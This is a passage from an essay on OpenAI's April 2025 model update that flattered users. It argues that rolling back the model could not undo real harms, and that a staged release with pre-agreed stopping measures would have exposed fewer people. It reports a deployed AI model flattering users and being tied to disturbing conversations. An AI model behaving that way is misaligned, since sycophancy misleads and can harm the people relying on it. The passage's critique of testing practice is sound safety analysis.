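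This argument depends on the company noticing the harm and being able to undo it. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, but it did not see the scale of the disturbing conversations that year because it wasn't yet looking for them. It could restore an old model in 24 hours, but doing so could not reverse a divorce or a death. Releasing a model to a small, randomly chosen group first would keep much of the benefit of real-world testing while exposing fewer people. OpenAI already does this with its A/B tests, but the April 2025 test measured whether people liked the model. It would have needed a different measure and a result, agreed beforehand, that would end the trial.
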